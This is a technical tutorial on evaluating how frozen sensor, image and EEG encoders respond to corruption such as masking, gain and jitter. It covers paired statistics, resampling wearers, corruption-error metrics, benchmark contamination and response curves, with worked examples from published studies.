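The wristband's developers freeze the encoder, its preprocessing, the activity classifier they fitted on clean windows, and every constant computed from training data. They corrupt only the test windows.

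No wearer should appear in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, a probe can exploit traits of that person, and the clean score tends to be too high. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) predicted death within 48 hours from 45,036 observations of 6,486 hospital patients in the HAIM-MIMIC-MM dataset. They kept all of a patient's observations in the same part of the data and calculated the normalisation constants on the training patients alone. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) also splits brain recordings by patient where identifiers exist, but splits one dataset by recording.

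The developers should also choose the probe before they see any results, because the choice can change which encoder scores higher. On 120 clean single-channel datasets, Turgut and Rueckert found that OTISv2 beat the much larger MOMENT encoder by 2.3 points with a nearest-neighbour probe but trailed it by 0.1 with logistic regression. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 frozen encoders on blood-cell images from one source and again on images from others. The median rank correlation was 0.65 with a nearest-neighbour probe and 0.45 with a linear one. A claim that one encoder is more robust than another is safer if it holds with two probes.

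### Giving every encoder the same damage

If two encoders receive different random masks, part of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Palo and colleagues avoided this on the hospital data. They damaged one of four feature groups at a time (structured records, physiological time series, chest X-rays or text) at three severity levels, which gave 12 conditions. At the mild level, they set each feature to zero with probability 0.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both values rose to 0.3 at the second level and 0.5 at the third. The random seed depended on the run, the feature group and the severity, but not on the model, so every model received the same masks and noise.

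Palo and colleagues damaged features that other software had already computed, so their scores are not evidence about how an encoder handles a damaged signal. Their seeding rule works equally well for raw recordings, though. For the wristband, the software can derive each seed from the window's identifier, the type of corruption and the draw number. Using a single random generator for the whole test would be riskier, because changing the batch size or the order of the windows could change the damage. Palo and colleagues also included severity in the seed, but leaving it out keeps the masks nested from level to level.

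Each window needs several draws, perhaps five, because a window near a decision boundary may be classified correctly under one mask and misclassified under another. A window's score is its average over the draws. Five draws for each of 4,000 windows do not give a sample of 20,000, because the repeated draws add no new people or movements.

### Clean and empty controls

The clean control should go through the same code as the corrupted windows, with the corruption strength set to zero. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Anyone who compares it with an uncompressed original will attribute both effects to the noise. Rounding or resampling could cause the same problem in a sensor test.

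Another useful control is to remove the input altogether. Palo and colleagues also predicted an enlarged heart from chest X-rays, ECGs and laboratory values. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Their model scored 0.758 on clean data, 0.769 when random numbers replaced every laboratory value, and 0.766 with no laboratory values at all. The simplest explanation is that the model gained nothing from the laboratory values, rather than that it was robust to noise in them.

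For the wristband, the classifier's score on an empty window is the baseline with no information about movement. An untrained encoder provides a different baseline, since even random weights preserve some of the signal. In *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), probes on an untrained encoder for brain recordings averaged 0.200 across seven tasks, versus 0.333 for a released pretrained model.

### When the probe or the normalisation changes too

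Refitting the probe on corrupted data changes what the test measures, as noted earlier, and so does adjusting any other part of the system:

| What the team adjusts on corrupted data | What the score then measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the existing system performs when damage arrives |
| The probe | How much usable information the frozen representation keeps |
| The normalisation statistics | How the system performs after adapting to unlabelled damaged data |
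| The encoder | How well a network can learn the task from damaged data |

These scores belong in separate columns. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) keeps four chest X-ray encoders frozen and, for each, trains a classifier on clean images. It then compares fine-tuned variants on the same distorted test images, so any difference comes from the parts after the encoder.

Normalisation is easier to overlook. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, normally using values stored during training. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced these with values from 32 unlabelled pictures with the same corruption and severity as the test images. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7% with its weights unchanged.

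That gain is possible only if the damage lasts long enough to collect a batch. For the wristband, 32 windows take more than five minutes, and all of them might come from one person sitting still. Benz and colleagues used a random sample of pictures showing many kinds of object, so their result may not apply to the wristband. The adjustment can also happen by accident, because batch normalisation uses the current batch's statistics whenever the software is in training mode. A team that forgets to switch to evaluation mode would report the adapted score as the frozen one.

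### How many windows and how many people

Each window has a clean result and a corrupted one, so the analysis should compare them in pairs. Let b be the share of windows that corruption changes from right to wrong, and c the share it changes from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is b − c, and the variance of the difference for a single window is

V = b + c − (b − c)².

Suppose moderate jitter lowers accuracy from 85% to 82%, with b = 5% and c = 2%. Then V is 0.069. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of windows, the variance would be 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.275, about four times as large.

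The number of windows needed to detect a drop of size δ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ², or 7.85 × V ÷ δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. To detect a drop of 3 points, the paired comparison needs 603 windows, while the unpaired one needs 2,400 in each set.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives similar figures for language models on a programming test with 164 questions. Two models that each score around 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. A frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same input, so the equivalent is to average over repeated corruption draws. This reduces the variation caused by the random mask, but not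 the variation caused by which wearers joined the study.

These calculations treat the windows as independent, but windows from one wearer resemble each other. If each wearer contributes m windows and the differences within a wearer have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 windows per wearer and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so the test needs about 3,600 windows from 36 people instead of 603 windows. Recording each person for longer barely reduces the number of people needed, because even with unlimited windows per person the test would still need about 30.

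Resampling wearers can give an interval that accounts for this grouping. The software samples wearers at random with replacement, keeps all the windows and random draws belonging to each, and recalculates the drop. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In this example, resampling individual windows instead would make the interval about 2.4 times too narrow.

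### Uncertainty from training seeds

Resampling wearers estimates the uncertainty for one fixed set of weights. This is enough for the wristband maker, who ships one encoder, but a researcher who claims that a training method produces stable encoders must also train several from different random seeds. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026) calculated their sample size from test-set variation alone. They then found that differences between families of point-cloud models recurred across seeds, but rankings of individual models did not.

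*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that act on small grid maps, separates the sources of variation. For a paired difference between two methods, the variance per training seed is

V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map ÷ n_m + σ²_noise ÷ (n_m n_r),

where n_m is the number of maps and n_r the number of repeated evaluations on each. In the wristband test, wearers replace maps and corruption draws replace repeated evaluations. More wearers and draws shrink the last two terms, but they leave σ²_seed untouched. The number of seeds needed is again 7.85 × V ÷ δ², although this is optimistic for very small numbers of seeds.

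Palo and colleagues ran their experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results across conditions for each seed before calculating the spread. When whole groups of features were missing from the hospital data, their model had a higher AUROC than Flex-MoE in all five runs. The mean difference was 0.0155, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.029. That interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of patients.

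Flex-MoE scored higher under corruption, 0.859 to 0.856, but five seeds are too few to tell which model is better. If the paired differences vary as much under corruption as they do with missing data, it would take roughly 90 seeds to detect a gap of 0.003 reliably.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing runs by seed reduces the variance only if seeds that suit one method tend to suit the other. In the missing-data comparison, the correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.26, and pairing cut the variance by about a quarter. The correlation may be even lower for two encoders with different architectures.

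Steps after the encoder can also add randomness. On one task in *EEGDash Corpus*, two frozen encoders scored 0.423 and 0.529, but each had a standard deviation between 0.18 and 0.28 over three downstream runs. The gap of 0.106 is therefore little evidence that one encoder is better than the other.

### Mean corruption error and its relative form

A test with many corruptions and levels produces a long table, and researchers often reduce it to one number. The usual choice for images is the mean corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, which compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. Take one corruption, with these error rates in percent:

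| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 50 | 70 | 200 |
| Reference | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 325 |

The corruption error is the ratio of the two sums:

200 ÷ 325 = 61.5%.

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over all corruptions. In ImageNet-C the reference is AlexNet, which therefore scores 100%.

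The relative form subtracts each model's clean error at every level before dividing:

(200 − 5 × 15) ÷ (325 − 5 × 30) = 125 ÷ 175 = 71.4%.

The model makes 61.5% as many errors as the reference, but its losses from corruption are 71.4% as large. Part of its advantage in the first ratio comes from being more accurate on clean data.

The two measures can rank real models in opposite orders. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. Its relative mCE is 105.0%, so it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when pictures are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of ResNet-50's improvement over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean pictures.

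The relative form has the opposite weakness, since an inaccurate classifier can score well on it. A classifier that guesses at random among five equally common activities has an error of 80% on clean data and at every severity level. Its relative corruption error is therefore zero, the best score in an ordinary comparison, although its plain corruption error is 400 ÷ 325, or 123%.

Neither ratio shows which severity levels produce the most errors. A model with a clean error of 15% and an error of 40% at every severity level would also score 61.5% and 71.4%, despite making twice as many errors as the first model under the lightest damage. It would therefore be the worse choice for a wristband whose signals mostly have light damage.

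The choice of reference can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has errors of 20% and 40% on two corruptions, and model B has errors of 30% and 28%. If the reference's errors are 40% and 80%, A scores 50% and B scores 55%. If the reference's errors are instead 80% and 40%, A scores 62.5% and B scores 53.8%, so the ranking reverses.

The relative ratio is unstable when the reference loses almost no accuracy. If both wristband encoders standardise each channel of each window, a constant gain reduces neither encoder's accuracy, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. For a test with only three corruptions, plain error rates are easier to read and avoid all these problems.

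### How a test set loses its meaning

A corruption benchmark is usually meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not been trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discouraged training on the test corruptions and asked researchers to disclose it if they did. However, excluding the exact test functions from training turned out not to be enough to ensure that the test corruptions were unfamiliar to the model.

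In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained networks on pictures overlaid with slightly shifted copies of themselves, which made them look blurred. The networks then did much better on motion blur, although the training had not used a blur function.

To measure how closely a test corruption resembles the training distortions, they described each by the average change it causes in a trained network's last hidden layer. They then took the distance from the test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training distortions. The nearest one matters more than the average because a network can learn to handle a corruption from a small share of similar examples. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error across 512 training schemes.

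Mintun and colleagues next built a benchmark from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C and set its levels so that an ordinary network would find the two about equally hard. Some of the error rates for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple distortions) | 49.2 | 52.4 |
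| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix give nearly equal improvements on ImageNet-C, at 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's improvement falls to 1.1 points and AugMix's to 5.3. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss, so the new benchmark is unlikely to be simply harder.

Sensor encoders face the same problem with masking. OTISv2 learned by reconstructing series that usually had around 70% of their patches hidden, so a test that removes 60% at random is milder than most of its training. The score would still be useful to a company whose devices lose data that way, but it would be weak evidence of how the encoder handles unfamiliar faults. Mintun and colleagues suggest holding back whole types of corruption for the final test, just as researchers hold back data. The wristband team could develop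 with white noise and random masks, then test once with coloured noise and gaps copied from real packet logs.

Very large training sets make it hard to reserve any type of corruption for testing. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. A model trained on such pictures may do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar corruptions.

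Li and colleagues built a replacement from six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. The rest shift strips of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five severity levels. The test uses 4,368 pictures in 16 broad classes, a number chosen to make a 3-point difference between models significant. The formula above gives 4,361 for an unpaired comparison at about 50% accuracy.

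The new benchmark separated models more clearly than other benchmarks of unfamiliar images. Across nine models trained on LAION data, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on the other benchmarks. The best model averaged 67.5% and a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, while the best of 19 human participants reached 55.2%. Fine-tuning one model on the distortions raised its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the distorted pictures still contained the information needed to classify them.

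The evidence that these distortions are less familiar is weaker. Li and colleagues measured a standard distance between sets of image features and found it was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower accuracy. But stronger damage would increase the distance and lower the accuracy even if the models had seen that kind of damage before. Li and colleagues tuned the hardest level until either people or a vision model did no better than chance. The distortions are also deliberately artificial, so the benchmark tests generalisation but shows little about how ordinary camera faults affect a model.

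### Corruptions that count twice

An average over corruptions can mislead if several of them are nearly the same. Suppose a wristband test includes three kinds of jitter and one kind of masking. A new encoder gains 12 points on each kind of jitter and loses 8 on masking. The average gain over the four is 7 points, but it would be 2 if the test included only one kind of jitter.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this redundancy by retraining. They train one network on clean data, another with corruption 1 added and a third with corruption 2 added. For each network they calculate robustness, R, as accuracy under a corruption divided by clean accuracy. The overlap score asks how much of the benefit of training on one corruption carries over to the other:

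overlap = ½ × [(R₂ of network 1 − R₂ of clean network) ÷ (R₂ of network 2 − R₂ of clean network) + (R₁ of network 2 − R₁ of clean network) ÷ (R₁ of network 1 − R₁ of clean network)].

R₁ and R₂ are robustness to corruptions 1 and 2, and any negative result counts as zero. As an example, let corruption 1 be white noise and corruption 2 coloured noise:

| Robustness to | Clean training | Trained on white noise | Trained on coloured noise |
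|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Coloured noise | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Training on coloured noise gives 0.24 of the possible 0.30 improvement on white noise, or 80%. Training on white noise gives 0.20 of the possible 0.40 improvement on coloured noise, or 50%. The overlap is the average of these two percentages, 0.65.

In ImageNet-C, Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap among the three noises, and considerable overlap between noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. Four published methods had improved robustness more on the three noises, four blurs and pixelation than on the other seven corruptions. One method that trained with adversarially chosen noise cut the corruption error by 21 points on those eight corruptions and by 5 points on the other seven.

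Two masking corruptions do not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One covers the picture's border with a single shade, and the other covers a random square. Three of the four methods did worse on them than an ordinary ResNet-50, so good results on ImageNet-C are weak evidence that an encoder can handle missing data.

The score is slow to compute, since the 15 corruptions required 30 trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. It also becomes unstable when training on a corruption brings almost no improvement, because the divisor is then close to zero. A small sensor test can avoid most of the problem by reporting masking, gain and jitter separately.

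### A minimal report

The table below has one row for each corruption at each severity level. Its values are invented to show the layout and assume an encoder that standardises each channel of each window. Changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals from resampling wearers, and drift is the median cosine distance.

| Corruption | Setting | Accuracy | Change from clean | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
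| None | Same code, strength zero | 85.0% | | 0 |
| Masking | 10% of samples | 84.1% | −0.9 (−2.2 to 0.4) | 0.03 |
| Masking | 30% of samples | 80.6% | −4.4 (−6.6 to −2.2) | 0.09 |
| Masking | 60% of samples | 66.2% | −18.8 (−22.3 to −15.3) | 0.24 |
| Gain | 0.9 and 1.1 | 85.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gain | 0.7 and 1.3 | 85.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gain | 0.4 and 1.6 | 85.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Jitter | 0.02 g | 84.7% | −0.3 (−1.2 to 0.6) | 0.01 |
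| Jitter | 0.063 g | 82.0% | −3.0 (−5.0 to −1.0) | 0.06 |
| Jitter | 0.2 g | 58.9% | −26.1 (−29.9 to −22.3) | 0.31 |

The settings that go with it fit in a short list:

- **Data:** 40 test wearers with 100 windows each, none of them in the training data.
- **Model:** the encoder's version, the probe and the layer that supplies the vector, with one training seed and therefore no claim about the training method.
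- **Damage:** added to the raw signal before standardisation, with the same mask on all three axes and each gap filled with the channel's mean.
- **Draws:** five per window for masking and jitter, with the seeds and code published.
- **Training exposure:** every augmentation or masking step used in training, and any known gaps or noise in the training recordings.

Reporting results at every severity level also lets readers check the averages. Li and colleagues list accuracies at all five levels for the model they fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the five values average 12% for geometric shapes and 45% for stickers, but the summary gives 64% and 25%. For the other four distortions, the averages match the summary to within 0.2 points, so the two discrepancies are probably errors in one of the tables.

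## How representations and task accuracy respond as corruption grows

A response curve plots accuracy, error or drift against the severity of a corruption. How steeply accuracy falls depends partly on the encoder, but noise also destroys information that no encoder can recover. Calculating this information loss first makes it easier to tell whether accuracy is low because the encoder is weak or because the noise has made the task impossible.

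### The limit that noise sets

Suppose each sample x of a signal is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and power 1. The sensor records y = x + ε, where the Gaussian noise ε has power N. The best estimate of x multiplies the reading by a factor a, and its average squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²N.

The first term comes from shrinking the signal and the second from the noise that remains. The sum is smallest at a = 1 ÷ (1 + N), where it equals N ÷ (1 + N). With the SNR as a plain ratio, 1 ÷ N, the smallest possible error is

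1 ÷ (1 + SNR).

| SNR | Plain ratio | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 dB | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0 dB | 1 | 0.5 |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 0.91 |

Always guessing 0 gives an error of 1, so using the recording at −10 dB reduces the error by only 9%. No other function of y can achieve a smaller average error when signal and noise are both Gaussian. An encoder is a function of y, so no later model can recover the clean samples from its output more accurately than this. This minimum error also equals 1 minus the square of the reference cosine similarity for jitter given earlier. At 0 dB, for example, it is 1 − 0.707² = 0.5.

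The formula treats neighbouring samples as unrelated, but real movement is smoother. In the earlier example, only a fifth of the white noise overlaps with the movement, so at a nominal 0 dB the signal-to-noise ratio within the shared frequency range is 5 instead of 1. The smallest possible error is then 1/6, or 0.17, instead of 0.5. An encoder that has learned what movement looks like can therefore achieve a lower error than the table lists, though there is still a minimum it can't go below.

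### Why a coarse label can outlast fine detail

A classifier can use all 500 samples to recover a single label. Suppose one axis of the wristband carries one of two known waveforms, both with power 1, where the second is the first turned upside down. The best classifier multiplies the recording by the first waveform, sample by sample, adds up the 500 products and checks the sign. The signal's contributions all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. With 500 samples, the error rate is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds √(500 × SNR).

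| SNR | Smallest error for 500 unrelated samples | Accuracy for two opposite waveforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.50 | 100% |
| −10 dB | 0.91 | 100% |
| −20 dB | 0.99 | 98.7% |
| −30 dB | 0.999 | 76% |
| −40 dB | 0.9999 | 59% |

At −20 dB, unrelated samples are almost completely lost, yet the classifier still picks the right waveform nearly every time. This task is unusually easy, since nobody's steps match a stored waveform and most activities differ in subtler ways. If the two waveforms differed only in a component carrying 1% of their power, the accuracy column would shift by 20 dB, to 98.7% at 0 dB and 76% at −10 dB. Telling walking from climbing stairs is probably closer to this second case, and telling sitting from running is probably closer to the first.

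### Plateau, slope and floor

As in many real curves, the values in the accuracy column stay near clean accuracy at first, then fall, and finally level off at a floor, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

Drift usually has no plateau. Under weak jitter it grows in proportion to σ from the start, whereas a prediction changes only when the drift overcomes the winning activity's lead. Take a window in which walking leads sitting by 1, and let jitter change that lead by a Gaussian amount with mean 0:

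| Standard deviation of the change | Chance that sitting overtakes walking |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 31% |

The drift doubles from each row to the next. The first doubling lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the second by nearly 14. When accuracy plateaus, the representation may still be changing, but the drift is small compared with most leads. Accuracy on a second task with smaller leads would start to fall at a smaller drift, even though the drift curve is the same.

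Three severity levels rarely show where accuracy starts to fall steeply. In the invented wristband report, accuracy was 82.0% with jitter of 0.063 g and 58.9% with 0.2 g. The steep drop could start just above 0.063 g or just below 0.2 g. Testing two more levels, at about 0.09 and 0.14 g, would narrow that range and require only two more passes over the test windows.

The plot should include a line for the accuracy floor, because a model that starts near chance cannot lose much accuracy. If the five activities are equally common, the wristband's floor is 20% whether the classifier ends up guessing at random or labels every heavily damaged window "sitting", though the product would behave very differently in the two cases.

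### Masking and scaling in *BEDTime*

Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), who built *BEDTime*, tested all three corruptions on models that match a time series to a description in words. In the harder of two matching tasks, the model chose the right description from four. Some models received the values as text, some received a plot, and two received the numbers directly. These models return answers rather than vectors, so the results show how accuracy changes as corruption grows, but not how far a frozen encoder's representations drift.

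Under random masking, accuracy stayed fairly stable until 25% of the values were missing and fell sharply once half or more were missing. That stability makes sense for descriptions of trends and cycles, which remain visible in three quarters of the points. Masking would affect a description of one brief spike more, because masking 25% of the values at random removes a single-sample spike a quarter of the time.

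Multiplying the series by 5 to 100 changed accuracy very little, and the language models improved slightly at the largest factor. We would expect a nearly flat curve, since "rises and then falls" describes a series equally well at any scale. However, the test only enlarged the values. Shrinking them could have removed digits through rounding, so the result may not hold for gain errors that reduce the values.

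Under Gaussian noise, the text-only models quickly fell below chance accuracy, while the other models declined more slowly. A model can score below chance by failing to answer as well as by answering wrongly. Sen and colleagues found that ChatTime refused to answer so often, even on clean data, that it scored below chance on four of the five datasets. Tests with noise should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

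Strong noise may also have changed the correct answer. In SUSHI, one of the five datasets, the series differ in noise level as well as in trend and cycle. If a series is described as smooth, adding enough noise makes that description false. The test then no longer measures corruption in the sense used here, and part of the fall in accuracy may come from the model detecting a real difference.

The length of the plateau can also depend on the model. When Sen and colleagues made the plots coarser, the GPT models kept strong accuracy until each block covered 8 to 16 original pixels per side. On the same series, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, dropped sharply at 4 pixels per side.

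### Curves for brain recordings

The brain-recording study *Beyond Accuracy* has one of the fullest sets of curves for sensor data. It compares six EEG foundation models with EEGNet, a network of 3,400 weights trained from scratch. The foundation models are pretrained on large collections of recordings for reuse in many tasks, and the largest has 69 million weights. The ten datasets cover real and imagined movement, responses to images, memory, sleep stages, open or closed eyes, and seizures.

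For the main results, the researchers fine-tuned the foundation models on clean recordings, so the curves describe networks adapted to each task, not frozen encoders. They then corrupted recordings from people who were not in the training data, using the same noise samples and channel masks for every model. One foundation model, BIOT, learned almost nothing on most tasks even without corruption, so the researchers left it out of the robustness comparison. They also excluded the two sleep datasets from the averages because these have only two and four channels.

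The researchers added white noise at SNRs from 10 dB down to −15 dB. At 5 to 10 dB, the models differed clearly, which the researchers call a model-limited regime. At −3 dB and below, most models converged towards a floor that depended on the task. The researchers call this a signal-limited regime, in which noise dominates regardless of architecture.

The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) over the remaining eight datasets. The noise column is each model's clean average minus its reported loss. Guessing would give 40.6% on average, because some tasks have two classes and others four. The last two columns give losses in percentage points when each channel had a 50% chance of being dropped.

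| Model | Clean | White noise at −5 dB | Loss from noise | Loss, channels zeroed | Loss, channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | 70.7% | 51.1% | 19.6 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| REVE | 69.3% | 49.2% | 20.1 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| CBraMod | 67.0% | 48.9% | 18.1 | 10.8 | not possible |
| BrainOmni | 66.7% | 60.4% | 6.3 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| EEGNet | 65.9% | 54.0% | 11.9 | 8.4 | not possible |
| LaBraM | 65.1% | 52.7% | 12.4 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

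The three most accurate models on clean recordings are the three least accurate at −5 dB. NeuroRVQ is 4 points ahead of BrainOmni on clean recordings but 9 points behind at −5 dB. Testing at only one of these noise levels would therefore lead to choosing the wrong model for the other.

The results also cast doubt on the signal-limited label. On a dataset with four kinds of movement, where guessing gives 25%, five of the models fell to between 25% and 30% at −5 dB. BrainOmni still scored 50%, so the noise had not erased the movement signal. Near-chance scores from several models are therefore weak evidence of a limit in the data, because a better model may still find the signal.

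BrainOmni's advantage may come from compressing the channels into 16 internal signals before its main layers. Averaging many channels reduces noise that is independent between them, as the test noise was. On the two sleep datasets, which have few channels to average, BrainOmni lost 41 and 51 points, about as much as the other models. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because all the models ended close to chance on those datasets. The researchers suggest that compression or pretraining on both magnetic and electrical brain recordings could be the cause. If it is compression, the advantage should shrink when the channels share noise, as they partly do on a real scalp.

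Filtering may explain some of the gap too. BrainOmni's preprocessing keeps frequencies from 0.1 to 96 Hz, while the other models' keeps 0.5 to 45 Hz. If the researchers set the noise power after filtering, BrainOmni's noise was spread over about twice the range, which would put roughly 3 dB less noise into the frequencies all the models use. Filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BrainOmni stayed above chance on some tasks even at −15 dB.

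Accuracy loss also depended on the type of label. When the eyes are closed, a strong rhythm dominates recordings from the back of the head. BrainOmni and NeuroRVQ lost only 2.7 and 6.3 points at −5 dB when distinguishing open from closed eyes. CBraMod lost 31.9 points on the same task and fell to chance accuracy, so an easy cue in the signal does not guarantee that a model relies on it. EEGNet's loss of 0.7 points on the memory task means very little because its clean accuracy was 51.2%, and guessing gives 50%.

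### Missing channels change the ranking

BrainOmni lost the least accuracy under white noise but the most when channels were set to zero. For the four models that accept any set of channels, the researchers also tested removing channels instead of zeroing them. This reduced BrainOmni's loss from 12.8 points to 2.4, so most of the loss came from the zeros rather than the missing data. REVE lost the least accuracy with zeroed channels, perhaps because its pretraining had included dropped channels. But on the task of telling open eyes from closed, REVE lost more accuracy with channels removed (8.7 points) than with them zeroed (6.6 points).

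Accuracy can depend more on which channels are missing than on how many. In the dataset with four movements, zeroing the channels over the brain's movement areas lowered every model's accuracy by 23.5 to 32.3 points, while zeroing a control region elsewhere lowered it by 0.7 to 9.7 points. A random dropout test averages over such differences only if it uses many masks, but *Beyond Accuracy* used one for each dataset and dropout probability.

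For the seizure data, the masks at probabilities of 30% and 50% happened to hide the same 7 of 19 channels. The inputs at these two levels are therefore identical, so any curve is flat between them whether or not the models tolerate more masking. Plotting accuracy against the share of channels removed would have put both levels at the same point.

### Pooling can produce a flat curve

The study also tested frozen encoders with a small trained classifier on top. With each model's usual pooling method, the encoders' average accuracy on clean data across all ten datasets ranged from 43% to 63%. NeuroRVQ scored 27.1% on the four movements, barely above chance, so noise could hardly have lowered its accuracy, and the small loss would make it look very robust.

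NeuroRVQ's classifier received the average of the vectors for all the pieces of a recording. When the researchers instead joined those vectors end to end (flattening), its accuracy on four tasks rose from about 51% to 72.5%, compared with 74.1% for EEGNet. Flattening also gives the classifier many more weights, so the researchers tested whether this explained the gain by repeating the average until it was as long as the flattened vector. This did not recover the gain, which suggests that averaging had discarded useful detail about where and when activity occurred.

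Researchers testing frozen encoders should therefore choose a pooling method that gives good accuracy on clean data before they plot any response curves. The best method on clean data may not be the best under noise, because averaging also cancels part of any noise that differs between pieces. The pooling comparison did not include corrupted recordings. Turgut and Rueckert's noise test of OTISv2 showed that the choice of probe has a similar but smaller effect.

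### When forecasting curves cross

Forecasting models show the same conflict between clean accuracy and noise tolerance. *EIDOS* learned to predict both future values and its own representation of the future. Chronos-2, which predicts only the values, was more accurate on clean data in a comparison of probabilistic forecasts over 97 forecasting settings.

With Gaussian noise at 0.8 times each series' standard deviation, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 dB, the error of *EIDOS* rose to 1.31 times its clean value. The errors of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 rose by more than half. The published curves divide each model's error by its own clean error, so they do not show which model forecasts better at a given noise level. A plot of the actual errors would show this. If Chronos-2's error rises by 50%, *EIDOS* overtakes it by the strongest noise level only if Chronos-2's clean error is less than about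 13% below that of *EIDOS*.

Comparing impulse noise, the second corruption, with Gaussian noise on a shared SNR axis can be misleading. At the strongest setting, 20% of the samples received a spike of 8 standard deviations, so the noise power was 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 times the signal power, an SNR of −11 dB. That is 20 times the power of the strongest Gaussian noise, yet the error of *EIDOS* rose only to about 1.7 times its clean value. Gaussian noise alters every sample, whereas the impulses left 80% of them unchanged until the series was normalised again.

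The paper attributes this stability to training on representations. But its experiments with parts of the method removed used clean data, and the model also differs from Chronos-2 in architecture and training data. The results support the claim that this forecaster is less sensitive to noise, but they don't yet show that the training objective is the reason.

### Faults that change the structure of the input

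In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters on six datasets with four kinds of fault at five levels. They placed each fault in a part of the history that mattered for the forecast and scored the forecast against the undamaged future values. The table gives the median rise in error and the rank correlation between the models' results on clean and faulty data.

| Fault | Median rise in error | Rank correlation with clean results |
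|---|---|---|
| A brief event with distorted timing | About 3.7% | 0.93 |
| A false relationship between channels | About 0.1% | 0.95 |
| A change of regime, with data missing around it | About 18,000% | 0.03 |
| A sensor fault that spreads to other channels | About 1,400% | 0.06 |

The models ranked almost the same under the first two faults as on clean data, but the clean ranking did not predict the ranking under the other two. The pretrained forecasters TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest average errors under faults, between 153 and 166. On clean data, TimesFM ranked second by squared error, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so the results support Zhao and colleagues' description of these models as the most accurate on clean data only in the case of TimesFM. All three lost 8% or less under the first two faults, so their high average errors reflect severe changes in the structure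 of the history rather than damage in general.

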